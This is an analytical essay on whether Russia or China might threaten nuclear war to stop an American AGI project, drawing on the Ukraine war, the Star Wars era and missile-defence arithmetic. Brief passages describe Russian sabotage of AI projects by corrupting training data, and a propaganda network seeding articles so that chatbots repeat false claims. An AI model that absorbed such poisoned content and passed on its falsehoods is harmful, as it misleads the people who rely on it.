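In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear forces. Russian drivers, who reportedly didn't know what they were carrying, brought trucks full of drones close to several air bases, including one in Siberia, and the drones took off from the trucks. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 military aircraft and destroyed about ten, including bombers that can carry nuclear missiles. Putin told Trump he would have to respond, and Russia did so with large conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities.

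The attacks most relevant to AI came in October 2026. According to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press story, Ukrainian drones hit five data centres in eleven days:

| Date | Site | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank |
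| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network |

The three Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Those machines have more than 80% of the chips in Russia's four strongest supercomputers of 2021. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether the drones damaged any supercomputers. The Balakovo centre was due to host Russia's largest supercomputer from 2027.

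Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reports that fire and smoke probably caused serious damage to all three Yandex machines. The centres cool their equipment with outside air, which may have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning the electronics could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. If so, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, may have disabled all three machines in four days.

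Russia had already attacked several Ukrainian data centres in September, when its defence ministry threatened Kyiv with a "digital detox". On 10 October it responded to the first strikes on Yandex by hitting a Ukrainian internet provider's data centre in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv. Five days later Putin said, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it" (Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026)). It isn't clear from the context whether he meant the attacks on Yandex and Sberbank or Russia's own attacks on Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Ukraine should have thought about the consequences first. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons in either report.

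The Kremlin discussed the attacks, held a meeting on information security and spoke to the army about protecting data centres. If it considered AI essential to Russia's survival, the loss of so much computing power should have caused more alarm. Medvedev's nuclear warning in November may have been partly about these attacks, but he didn't single them out.

The mild response has other possible explanations. The Yandex chips were a 2020 model, Sberbank could still release GigaChat 4 six weeks later, and Russia had plenty of conventional missiles to punish Ukraine with. It couldn't use them against the United States without starting a much larger war. Losing its own computers is also a different danger from facing a rival's AGI. If anything, the strikes will make it harder for Russia to keep up, which strengthens one premise of the argument that it would make a nuclear threat.

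Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers show that Moscow's real threshold for nuclear use is high, at least against a country it can hit hard by other means. An American attack on the same targets would be much more dangerous because Moscow might see it as the start of an attempt to disarm Russia, whereas Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

### What the threats may have prevented

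People who think the threats worked usually point out that no NATO member sent combat troops to fight in Ukraine, and that in March 2022 the alliance refused to enforce a no-fly zone there. Biden said a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be "World War III". Keeping NATO out of the fighting is probably the greatest benefit Russia has had from its nuclear weapons in the war.

But Russia's nuclear weapons had this effect largely without the threats. In December 2021, two months before Putin's warnings, Biden had already ruled out sending troops to defend Ukraine. American leaders knew what Russia's arsenal could do without Putin reminding them. Perkovich calls this background effect general deterrence. The threats may have strengthened it among European voters, who had thought much less about nuclear war than officials had.

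The evidence that Moscow delayed arms deliveries is better, because some leaders gave nuclear war as a reason for their caution. Perkovich cites a report from April 2022 that the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, mentioned the risk of nuclear war when he refused to send tanks. He agreed to send them nine months later. Other delays were longer:

| Step | Early refusal | Approval or delivery | Delay |
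|---|---|---|---|
| German tanks | April 2022 | January 2023 | 9 months |
| American ATACMS missiles | May 2022 | October 2023 | 17 months |
| Permission to fire ATACMS deep into Russia | May 2022 | November 2024 | 30 months |

Those who think the threats were a bluff consider delays like these a serious mistake. In early 2023, for instance, Russia had time to build the fortifications in southern Ukraine that stopped Ukraine's offensive that summer. If earlier deliveries of tanks and missiles could have prevented this, Putin's threats may have helped the Russian army a great deal.

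It is hard to say how much of each delay was due to fear. The Pentagon had few ATACMS to spare, crews needed training, and Scholz didn't want Germany to send tanks unless the United States did too. Governments also had to persuade voters to pay for the war. Even if fear explains only a third of the ATACMS delay, it held up the missiles by nearly six months.

The threats became less effective with repetition. Western governments usually increased their support for Ukraine in small steps, sending shorter-range rockets before longer-range ones and allowing strikes near the border before strikes deep inside Russia. Each time Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons, the next step looked safer. Moscow never judged any single step to be worth a nuclear war. Its threats probably influenced governments most before they acted, and had very little effect on decisions already carried out.

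### Karaganov's complaint

Sergei Karaganov, the foreign-policy expert who wants Russia to frighten Europe with nuclear weapons, thinks instead that Moscow has threatened too little. In his 2023 article he complained that Russia had set its threshold for nuclear use far too high. He wanted it to escalate quickly, for example by warning people to leave areas near possible targets in Europe, and to strike if that failed. He was betting that no sane American president would retaliate for a strike on Poznań if that meant losing Boston.

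Putin has been polite about Karaganov's idea but hasn't adopted it. At the Valdai forum in October 2023, he told Karaganov that he saw no need to change the nuclear doctrine. In June 2024, when Karaganov asked him on stage whether Russia should hold a nuclear pistol to the West's temple, Putin replied that the conditions for using nuclear weapons had not arisen. He did lower the doctrine's threshold for nuclear use that November, so Karaganov's side has had some influence. Other Russian experts disagreed strongly with Karaganov. Dmitry Stefanovich and two colleagues replied in the newspaper Kommersant that nuclear war was a bad way to solve problems.

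Karaganov is right that threats lose their effect when they aren't backed by action. US officials paid most attention in autumn 2022, when they thought they saw real preparations. Even then, the United States warned Russia, China publicly disapproved, and Russia lost Kherson. A more dangerous threat might have achieved more, but it would also have raised the risk of a war that Putin evidently wants to avoid.

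Any Russian leader who becomes frightened enough about AGI could adopt his argument. An adviser could tell the president that earlier threats failed because nobody believed them, and that this time Russia should move warheads out of storage before making a demand.

### From Ukraine to AGI

All these cases come from a war on Russia's border. Moscow was fighting over land it claimed, or warning others away from land that everyone agrees is Russian. An American AI project would be thousands of kilometres away and wouldn't be attacking anyone. Perkovich's questions about statements make the difference easier to see. He answers them only for 2022, and the entries here for the other three cases are rough judgements:

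| Question | Autumn 2022 | Kaliningrad, 2026 | Demand to halt an American AGI project | Warning not to use AI against Russia's nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Putin make the threat himself? | Yes | Yes | He would have to | He would have to |
| Is the demand clear? | Fairly | Yes | No, because AGI is hard to define | Yes |
| Do the losses meet Russia's criteria? | Arguably | Only after an attack | No | Only after an attack |
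| Is immediate action necessary? | Perhaps, if the front collapsed | No | Only if Moscow thought AGI was very close | Only if an attack seemed near |

The warning about nuclear command looks a lot like the one about Kaliningrad. Both are meant to protect something that plainly belongs to Russia, and the other side can comply by doing nothing. A demand to halt an AGI project is more like Moscow's attempts to stop Western arms deliveries, which slowed some deliveries but didn't end them.

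AI would probably advance in small steps, as Western aid to Ukraine did. A company might train a slightly larger model each quarter, or give its systems a little more of the research. None of these steps would look worth a nuclear war, and each one that passed without a Russian response would make the next look safer. Moscow might do better by objecting to a single dramatic event, such as an American announcement of AGI, but by then the project would have succeeded.

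The United States would also have more reason to resist a threat over AGI. Ukraine isn't an American ally, and Washington could delay a shipment of missiles without much harm to its own security, whereas a delay to AGI might let China win the race. But Russia would have more reason to press its demand if it expected to lose its independence, and it couldn't hit back at the United States with conventional missiles as freely as it does at Ukraine. Russia's conduct in the Ukraine war is therefore weak evidence of what a desperate Russian government would do.

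Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 suggest what a threat over AGI would look like at first. It would probably start as a hint from someone the Kremlin could disown, such as Medvedev. The Soviet Union did something similar in 1969, when a journalist with KGB connections wrote in a London newspaper that Russian missiles were aimed at China's nuclear sites, but added that there were no noticeable preparations for war in Moscow. The threat would be much more serious if Putin repeated it himself and attached a demand. Secret movements of warheads would be worse still, and after 2022 Washington would have a good chance of noticing them.

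A delay could also be worth more in AI than it was in Ukraine, though perhaps not to Russia. Scholz held back German tanks for nine months. If Moscow held up an American AI project for that long, China, which is only about six months behind, could take the lead, and Russia would still be behind. Risking nuclear war for that outcome would make sense only if Moscow trusted China with AGI much more than it trusts the United States.

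## Whether AGI would endanger Russia's arsenal, and what Moscow could do without threats

An American AGI would probably make Russia's missiles and submarines easier to find. It is much less likely to let the United States destroy nearly all of them at once and be confident beforehand that the attack would succeed. Russia could also protect its arsenal, or slow a rival's AI project, without threatening anyone. Many of these measures take years, so they can replace a nuclear threat only if AGI changes the military balance slowly enough.

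### What a disarming strike would need

Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case that AI could break nuclear deterrence. In AI Frontiers, Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. The attacker would have to do all of these things almost simultaneously:

| Task | What AI could add | What Russia could do about it |
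|---|---|---|
| Stop Russia from launching on warning | Malware in warning and command systems | Isolate its networks, delegate launch authority |
| Find every submarine | Combined data from sonar, satellites and underwater drones | Stay in protected waters, use decoys and jamming |
| Find every mobile launcher | Very fast analysis of satellite images | Disperse, hide in tunnels, build decoys |
| Shoot down the surviving missiles | Cheaper interceptors that are better at recognising decoys | Add decoys, or use weapons that go around the shield |

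It would also have to destroy the silos, but their positions are known.

His argument is mainly about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a missile shield is a losing investment. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while Russia's costs stayed the same, stopping a missile would cost less than building one. Research and administration made up roughly half to 70% of spending at two American rocket companies he examined, and he expects AI to do most of that work.

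But even if AI did all of it for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, and his example requires a factor of a hundred. Pimpale expects further savings on parts and production, and defence contractors have more paperwork to save on than most companies, so a tenfold fall isn't absurd, though that forecast depends as much on factories as on AI.

Launching on warning means firing missiles before the enemy's land. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the longer version of the analysis, Pimpale treats preventing a Russian launch on warning as the task that depends least on AI. American submarines close to the coast could hit even inland silos in about ten minutes. He cites a 2006 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. Russia's warning radars have improved since then and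 now cover every direction, but only six of ten planned early-warning satellites are in orbit. Moscow might lose a few more minutes to a cyberattack.

Lieber and Press counted 799 targets and estimated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy them, over a thousand more than it now deploys. More accurate missiles would reduce the number of warheads needed. The United States could also load warheads from storage, but that would take time and Russia might notice.

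Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale says laser-equipped satellites might see 200 metres down in clear weather, but he concedes that only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously. Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed with Nikita Lalwani by 80,000 Hours, thinks it would take an enormous number of drones to cover even part of an ocean.

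The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the Atlantic. Russian submarines now generally stay closer to home, where Russia can protect them and interfere with American sensors. They can also use decoys that play recorded submarine sounds. James Fearon suggests Lake Baikal as a hiding place in a footnote to his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, though Russia would first have to transport a submarine there.

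The mobile launchers are most vulnerable in peacetime, when Russia keeps them in garrisons. In a crisis they would disperse. AI should be useful for finding them in satellite images, since the United States already collects more images than people can examine. Russia has fairly simple countermeasures, such as netting, tunnels and dummy vehicles. If each of its 198 mobile missiles had four convincing decoys, the attacker would have to find and hit 990 objects.

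### How many warheads would get through

Suppose a strike destroys a share *p* of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads before launch, and a shield stops a share *q* of the rest. The average number that arrive is

$$1796\,(1-p)(1-q).$$

| Destroyed before launch | No shield | Shield stops 50% | Shield stops 90% | Shield stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 90 | 45 | 9 | 0.9 |
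| 99% | 18 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Even if a strike destroyed 99% of the warheads and a shield stopped 90% of the rest, an average of 1.8 warheads would still arrive. If each warhead's fate were independent of the others, the chance that at least one reached its target would be about 83%.

Warheads wouldn't survive or be lost independently in an attack, because many are carried together. An attacker that missed a single Borei-class submarine would leave Russia with about 64 warheads. Even a missile defense that independently stopped each one 99% of the time would have a 47% chance of letting at least one through.

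The United States is far from that. According to Pimpale, it has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of success. If each were aimed at a different warhead, they would stop about 24 of the submarine's 64. At the same success rate, a 99% shield would need six interceptors per warhead, or 384 for this one submarine. If every warhead came with nine decoys that the defence couldn't tell apart from it, the number would rise to 3,840.

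Interceptors in orbit could avoid some of this by hitting missiles before they release their warheads and decoys. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 such interceptors. Donald Trump's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, is a first step toward such a system. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A tenfold fall in costs would make that shield affordable, but Russia's arsenal would still be much harder to stop.

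### Could anyone be sure it would work?

Fearon's case that deterrence will last depends less on particular sensors than on whether an attacker could be confident of success. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right together, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. Fearon thinks that even a superintelligent system couldn't give a reliable probability of success, because the information doesn't exist. For example, if a Russian general privately tossed a coin to decide where to send a launcher, no amount of computing would reveal the result before the order went out. A president who ordered the strike would therefore risk losing several cities on the basis of an untested forecast.

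Pimpale accepts that this has protected deterrence so far, but argues that the side with better AI would answer each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent a new one. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could be ready to disarm its rival in two to five years. His argument is plausible for satellites and software, but less so for dummy trucks and tunnels, which Russia can build without advanced AI. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI would also help the side that is hiding, for example by faking satellite images or steering underwater drones that imitate submarines. Russian models about a year behind the best might be good enough for much of this.

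Fearon has the stronger argument about a deliberate attack, but a partial capability could still hurt Russia. American governments have long wanted the ability to limit damage in a nuclear war, and Winter-Levy explains that people with this aim see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. An American president who expected to lose only two might push Russia harder in a crisis.

Russian generals might also expect the worst, whatever the engineers say. Fearon himself considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

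### Whether Moscow would see AGI coming

To make a threat before a rival had AGI, Moscow would need to know that the rival was close. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe it had happened. The Modern War Institute article argues that nothing similar would reveal the first superintelligence. Even its makers might take a while to agree on what they had built.

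Russia would have some clues about American progress. American AI companies advertise their advances, and large data centres are visible from space. Moscow might also infer that the Americans were secretly building AGI if leading AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

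Moscow might also mistake ordinary behavior for a sign of AGI. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence ran Operation RYaN, which searched for subtle signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights on late in Western ministries, though nobody was planning one. A search for signs of AGI could easily produce similar false alarms, because a company that becomes secretive may just be protecting a product.

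Russia would notice new weapons built with AGI's help more easily than improvements in intelligence analysis. Winter-Levy distinguishes between analysis of data the United States already collects, which could improve overnight without outsiders noticing, and new sensors or interceptors, which would be visible in large numbers across the oceans and the sky. Better analysis might suddenly expose Russia's mobile launchers, but a disarming strike would also need a missile shield, and Russia could hardly miss tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit. The United States might disguise some of the hardware. Pimpale imagines it hiding nuclear warheads inside a fake data centre in space, but this would break the Outer Space Treaty, and the plan would fail if a single spy discovered it.

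This weakens the argument that Moscow must act before AGI exists. If Pimpale's estimate of two to five years is about right, Russia would have time to respond after AGI appeared, and much better evidence of what it was responding to. It would lose that time if AI made both weapons design and manufacture extremely fast. Waiting might also make an attack on the AI project useless, because the models would already exist and the Americans could have copied them.

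### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

Russia's simplest response would be to keep more submarines at sea and more launchers out of their garrisons. This would be expensive and wear out crews and vehicles, but it would need no new technology.

Moscow could also make the order to retaliate harder to stop. Goldstein and Salib point out that a warhead is fairly primitive and has no network connection, so an AGI couldn't simply hack it. The leaders and the systems that carry their orders are easier targets, so they expect frightened governments to consider delegating launch authority or building a "dead hand".

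Russia already has something close to this in Perimeter, the 1980s Soviet system that Medvedev reminded Trump about. If officers in a deep bunker lose contact with Moscow after nuclear explosions on Russian soil, they can launch special rockets that radio the firing order to whatever missiles are left.

According to Pimpale, Perimeter only passes authority to the people in the bunker, who still have to decide whether to retaliate. He cites a retired Soviet general, Danilevich, who said planners briefly considered a fully automatic system but rejected it because it might start a war by accident. Winter-Levy says Perimeter's designers meant it to trigger retaliation automatically, and people often describe it as fully automatic. Pimpale's account is more convincing, since the Soviet leadership had little reason to trust its own sensors. In 1983 a Soviet warning satellite registered sunlight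 on clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

Fear of a rival's AI might lead Moscow to remove people from nuclear decisions. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist, argues that nuclear states are more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways when they are less confident that they could retaliate. Russia would fit that pattern if it came to think that rivals could detect its submarines. The United States and China have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, whereas Russia has been more ambiguous, as the Modern War Institute article notes.

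An automatic system would also make some Russian nuclear threats easier to believe. Washington doubts that Russian leaders would choose to destroy their own country, but an automatic system could launch without their decision. Moscow could plausibly program it to respond to nuclear explosions in Russia, but not to an American company finishing training a model, because no sensor could detect that reliably and a mistake would be fatal to Russia too.

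### Weapons that go around a shield

Russia is already developing weapons that don't travel like ballistic missiles, including the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile. Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would not stop a torpedo heading for New York.

Fearon suggests that Russia could leave such torpedoes on the seabed before a war, or smuggle small nuclear devices into American cities. Traffickers get large quantities of drugs past American customs, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025. But weapons under Russian control would be safer for Russia and everyone else. Moscow would have to trust whoever was looking after a nuclear weapon in a foreign warehouse, and if the FBI found it, the discovery alone could start a war.

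### Bendett on Russia's use of AI

Moscow could also try to weaken its rivals with the AI it has. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, gives the fullest account of this in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024). He expects Russia to stay behind the United States and China in the near to medium term, but to remain dangerous because it doesn't need the best AI for what it wants to do.

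The Russian military concentrates on drones and on software that helps commanders make sense of data. Russian military writers expect machines to replace people in combat eventually, but for now they want people to stay in control. Bendett also thinks Russia is likely to use AI in managing its nuclear forces. Outside the battlefield, the government heavily emphasizes propaganda and cyber operations. These are asymmetric tools, which target a stronger opponent's weaknesses instead of matching its strengths.

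He predicts that Moscow may take greater risks as it falls further behind, and argues that it may deploy AI less carefully the more vulnerable it feels. *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a study of Russian military AI by the Hamburg research group DAIO, similarly found that Russia was acting out of both hope of closing the gap with the West and fear of Western technology.

Bendett wrote in May 2024 and relied mainly on public Russian sources, which often exaggerate what the army can do. His prediction is about the risks of using AI, such as putting an unreliable system in charge of a drone or a warning network. It isn't evidence that Moscow would threaten nuclear war, but a government that grows bolder with one kind of risk may grow bolder with others.

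### Spying and sabotage

Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project gave Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, which probably saved it a year or two. Russian spies could do the same for AI. Pimpale suspects that leading AI companies are close in capability partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, so there may be plenty to steal. Stolen methods would be especially useful to Sberbank and Yandex, which can't afford many failed experiments, though they wouldn't solve the shortage of chips. Spies could also tell Moscow how close the Americans were to AGI and whether they were working on anything that threatened Russia's submarines.

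Russia could use sabotage to delay an AGI project. Pimpale lists disrupting the supply of chips and equipment, corrupting training data and interfering with training runs. Russia has experience with deniable attacks. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig and Birmingham, and Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence. A similar fire at a factory that makes electrical transformers for data centres might delay a project by months, because companies wait a long time for large transformers. A single fire can also look like an accident.

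A Russian propaganda network called Pravda already publishes millions of articles that appear to be written for AI models to absorb, since hardly any people read them. The articles can make a chatbot repeat false claims about Ukraine, but they are unlikely to make a model much less capable, because developers filter their data and would notice if a new model did badly at mathematics or programming.

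The main advantage of sabotage is that the victim may not know whom to punish. Karl Mueller makes this point in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that threats of retaliation work poorly against covert attacks. But secrecy makes sabotage useless for bargaining. If Moscow denies damaging a data centre, it can't offer to stop in return for access to American AI. It can only delay the project and hope that nobody traces the attack.

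Delay helps Russia more if it uses the time. In an extra year, Russia could build decoys and bury cables to its missile silos, but it probably couldn't catch up in AI.

### How Moscow responded to Star Wars

The Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1983. On 23 March, Ronald Reagan announced the missile shield that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". The shield would have needed sensors and computers that could follow thousands of objects at once. The Soviet computer industry was years behind America's and relied heavily on copies of IBM designs.

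Soviet leaders feared that the shield would help the United States strike first. It might not stop a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) describes another fear, neglected in most histories, that lasers in orbit could hit targets on the ground. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that Washington was really developing "a new strategic offensive weapon" that could carry out a first strike almost instantly.

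This was more than propaganda. In the same year, two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn down cities in minutes. Physicists who advised the State Department agreed in 1986 that such weapons were possible, but thought them much less effective than nuclear missiles. Reagan assured Gorbachev that SDI had no such purpose, but Gorbachev had already told him that neither side could rely on assurances of good intentions.

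Soviet scientists were calmer than the politicians. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defence industry adviser at Communist Party headquarters. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000.

The defence industry asked for a Soviet version anyway. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, one for missile defences on the ground and one for weapons in space. They were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case Moscow decided to build a shield. Many of the projects dated from the 1970s, and their designers had relabelled them to get money. Podvig therefore doubts that the response to SDI put much extra strain on the Soviet economy.

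The most spectacular result was Skif-DM, an 80-tonne test craft for a space laser. By the time it was ready, Gorbachev was trying to persuade the Americans to keep weapons out of space, so his government cancelled most of the experiments on board. The craft launched in May 1987, pointed the wrong way when its engines fired, and fell into the Pacific.

The more useful response began in October 1986, two days after Reagan and Gorbachev had failed to agree at Reykjavik. The Politburo asked for ways to defeat a shield instead of copying it. The plans it received in 1987 included these:

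- faster engines, so that missiles spend less time as easy targets
- missiles that spin and have heat-absorbing coatings, so that a laser can't burn through one spot
- better decoys, and warheads that manoeuvre or glide
- missiles with five to ten separate second stages, which would multiply the number of targets early in the flight
- weapons to destroy the shield's satellites.

Most of this was relatively cheap and used technology that Soviet factories already had. According to Podvig, these plans gave the leadership the confidence to negotiate cuts in nuclear weapons without first stopping SDI. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. When Reagan told him in Washington later that year that the US meant to deploy the shield, Gorbachev replied, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

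The change was more gradual than that suggests. Westwick shows that Moscow kept linking SDI to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989, and he gives more weight to Gorbachev's growing control over the military. The two explanations are compatible, since a leader who wanted to stop worrying about SDI would have welcomed a list of cheap countermeasures.

Moscow threatened to compete with SDI. In December 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’* reported that two Soviet military writers had proposed mines in space, laser-resistant coatings, and more and better missiles. The Soviet Union didn't threaten nuclear war to make Reagan stop his research, even though it had tens of thousands of warheads and believed the programme might help America disarm it.

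Work on some of the countermeasures continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. One project became the Topol-M missile, which Russia first deployed in 1997. Another, a gliding warhead, flew twice in 1990 and again in 2004. It is probably the ancestor of Avangard, which entered service in 2019.

### How far SDI resembles AGI

As with SDI, Moscow has to judge an American AGI programme that is years from producing results and that Washington promises not to abuse. The Soviet response to SDI suggests that Russia would complain loudly, start some expensive imitations, and then look for a cheap way to make the American advantage worthless.

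AGI differs from SDI in important ways. Velikhov's commission could use physics to estimate how powerful a laser had to be and how long it would take to build. Nobody can do the same for AGI, so Russian scientists may not be able to calm their leaders down. SDI was also a single kind of weapon, whereas AGI might improve submarine detection, cyberattacks and missile defence together, then help to defeat whatever Russia did in response. The Soviet Union also had about a decade before it expected to need the countermeasures. The gliding warhead took over 30 years from design to service.

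SDI also failed. Soviet leaders never had to decide how to respond to a working missile shield, so their restraint is only moderate evidence of what Russia would do if its submarines became detectable. It is better evidence of what Russia would do earlier, while the technology is frightening but unproven, which is when it would have to make any threat to stop an AGI project.

### Substitutes or first steps

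Whether the alternatives replace a nuclear threat depends a good deal on how long they take. The times below are rough estimates for Russia:

| Option | Time needed | Effect on nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|
| Send out launchers and submarines | Days | A nuclear signal in itself |
| Delegate or automate launch | Weeks to years | Makes a warning against attack more believable |
| Build decoys, tunnels and buried cables | Months to years | Reduces the need for a threat |
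| Sabotage an AI project | Months | Delays the problem, but could cause a crisis if discovered |
| Steal AI models or methods | Months to years | Reduces the need for a threat |
| Deploy new kinds of weapons | A decade or more | Reduces the need, but also gives Moscow more to threaten with |

If Moscow has five years, it can do most of this. Decoys, tunnels and more submarines on patrol would protect its ability to retaliate at far less risk than demanding that the United States shut down an AI project. They also wouldn't require American consent. After taking these precautions, Moscow might still warn Washington not to attack its nuclear forces, and the warning would be more believable because those forces would be more likely to survive.

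If Moscow has only a few months, the slow options are useless. It could still disperse its launchers, send submarines to sea and give more officers the authority to fire. It might intend these steps as protection, but to Americans watching by satellite, they would look like preparations for nuclear war. Russia could then make a nuclear threat without having decided to, and would be tempted to attach a demand.

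Sabotage could also lead to a nuclear crisis. If the FBI traced a fire at an American data centre to Russian military intelligence, Washington might retaliate with a cyberattack on Russia. Russian officers who already feared an AI-enabled attack on their command systems could mistake the retaliation for the start of that attack.

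## Whether China or another nuclear state is more likely to make the threat

Russia is the nuclear state most likely to bring up nuclear war in a dispute over AGI. China is more likely to make a specific demand about an American AI project, but it could back that demand with trade or negotiation, and it has a fair chance of catching up if it waits. If the United States were behind China, Washington might be as likely as Moscow to make a nuclear threat.

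The table below compares the nine nuclear states on five questions. The answers are rough judgements. "The leader" means the United States, except in the American row, where it means China.

| State | Could it destroy the leader? | Could it get AGI itself? | Do its leaders treat AGI as decisive? | Is its second strike secure? | Does it have cheaper options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Not soon | Not in public | Yes | Some |
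| China | Many of its cities | Yes | Unclear | Improving | Many |
| United States, if China led | Yes | Yes | Many do | Yes | Many |
| North Korea | A few cities at most | No | No sign of it | Doubtful | Hacking |
| Pakistan | No | No | No sign of it | Doubtful | Help from China |
| India | No, though it could devastate China | Perhaps later | No sign of it | Partly | Partnership with Washington |
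| Britain | Many of its cities, in theory | Unlikely alone | Not as a threat from an ally | Yes | Alliance |
| France | Many of its cities, in theory | Perhaps later | Not as a threat from an ally | Yes | Alliance |
| Israel | No | Unlikely alone | No sign of it | Probably | Alliance |

For a state with every reason to make the threat, the answers would be yes, no, yes, yes and no. Russia comes closest to this pattern, but its leaders don't publicly treat a rival's AGI as decisive, and it has some less drastic options.

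### China's fear of being disarmed

Most writing on AI deterrence focuses on China, and the history of China's arsenal partly supports that focus. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that Beijing sizes its nuclear force against whichever country it considers its main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could retaliate against Soviet cities. After 2011 it was the United States, which the old force could barely reach. China has built about 320 missile silos since 2020, and the Pentagon says China has begun to develop the ability to launch on warning. Zhang thinks the main motive for the buildup is fear that American missiles and missile defences could leave China unable to retaliate.

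AGI might make that fear come true, and for China sooner than for Russia. If a strike destroyed 99% of China's 620 warheads and missile defenses stopped 90% of the rest, an average of 0.6 would get through, compared with 1.8 for Russia's deployed strategic force. Even 0.6 overstates China's ability to retaliate, because the 620 includes warheads that are in storage or assigned to missiles that can't reach the United States.

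China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in a white paper in November 2025. To threaten nuclear war over an AI project, Beijing would have to abandon its best-known nuclear commitment and make the kind of threat its leaders have always condemned. According to Zhang, China built the bomb partly to resist "nuclear blackmail" after the crises of the 1950s. In Downes and Glaser's list of ten nuclear threats that came with a demand, China appears only as a target.

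American officials doubt that China would keep the promise in a crisis. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) reports that American strategists expect Beijing to threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war. One limited precedent is from 2005, when a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked its territory with conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese government said this was his personal opinion. Taiwan is a much older and more emotional issue for Beijing than AI, and it has produced few nuclear threats, so AGI probably wouldn't produce many either.

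### What Beijing says about AGI

Chinese officials have said more than Putin about the dangers of very advanced AI, but they usually present them as dangers to everyone. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published in November on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. It added that no single country could manage such risks. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that the article may reflect only the journal's view and that it didn't call for a slowdown.

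Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" over AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin calls this his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, worries that AI could endanger the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026).

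A government with these fears has reason to negotiate with Washington or tighten control at home. Fear of American domination would be a better reason for a threat. The bluntest expression of that fear came from someone outside the government, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank. He said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026)). He recommended open-source AI as a way to prevent such dominance and didn't mention nuclear weapons.

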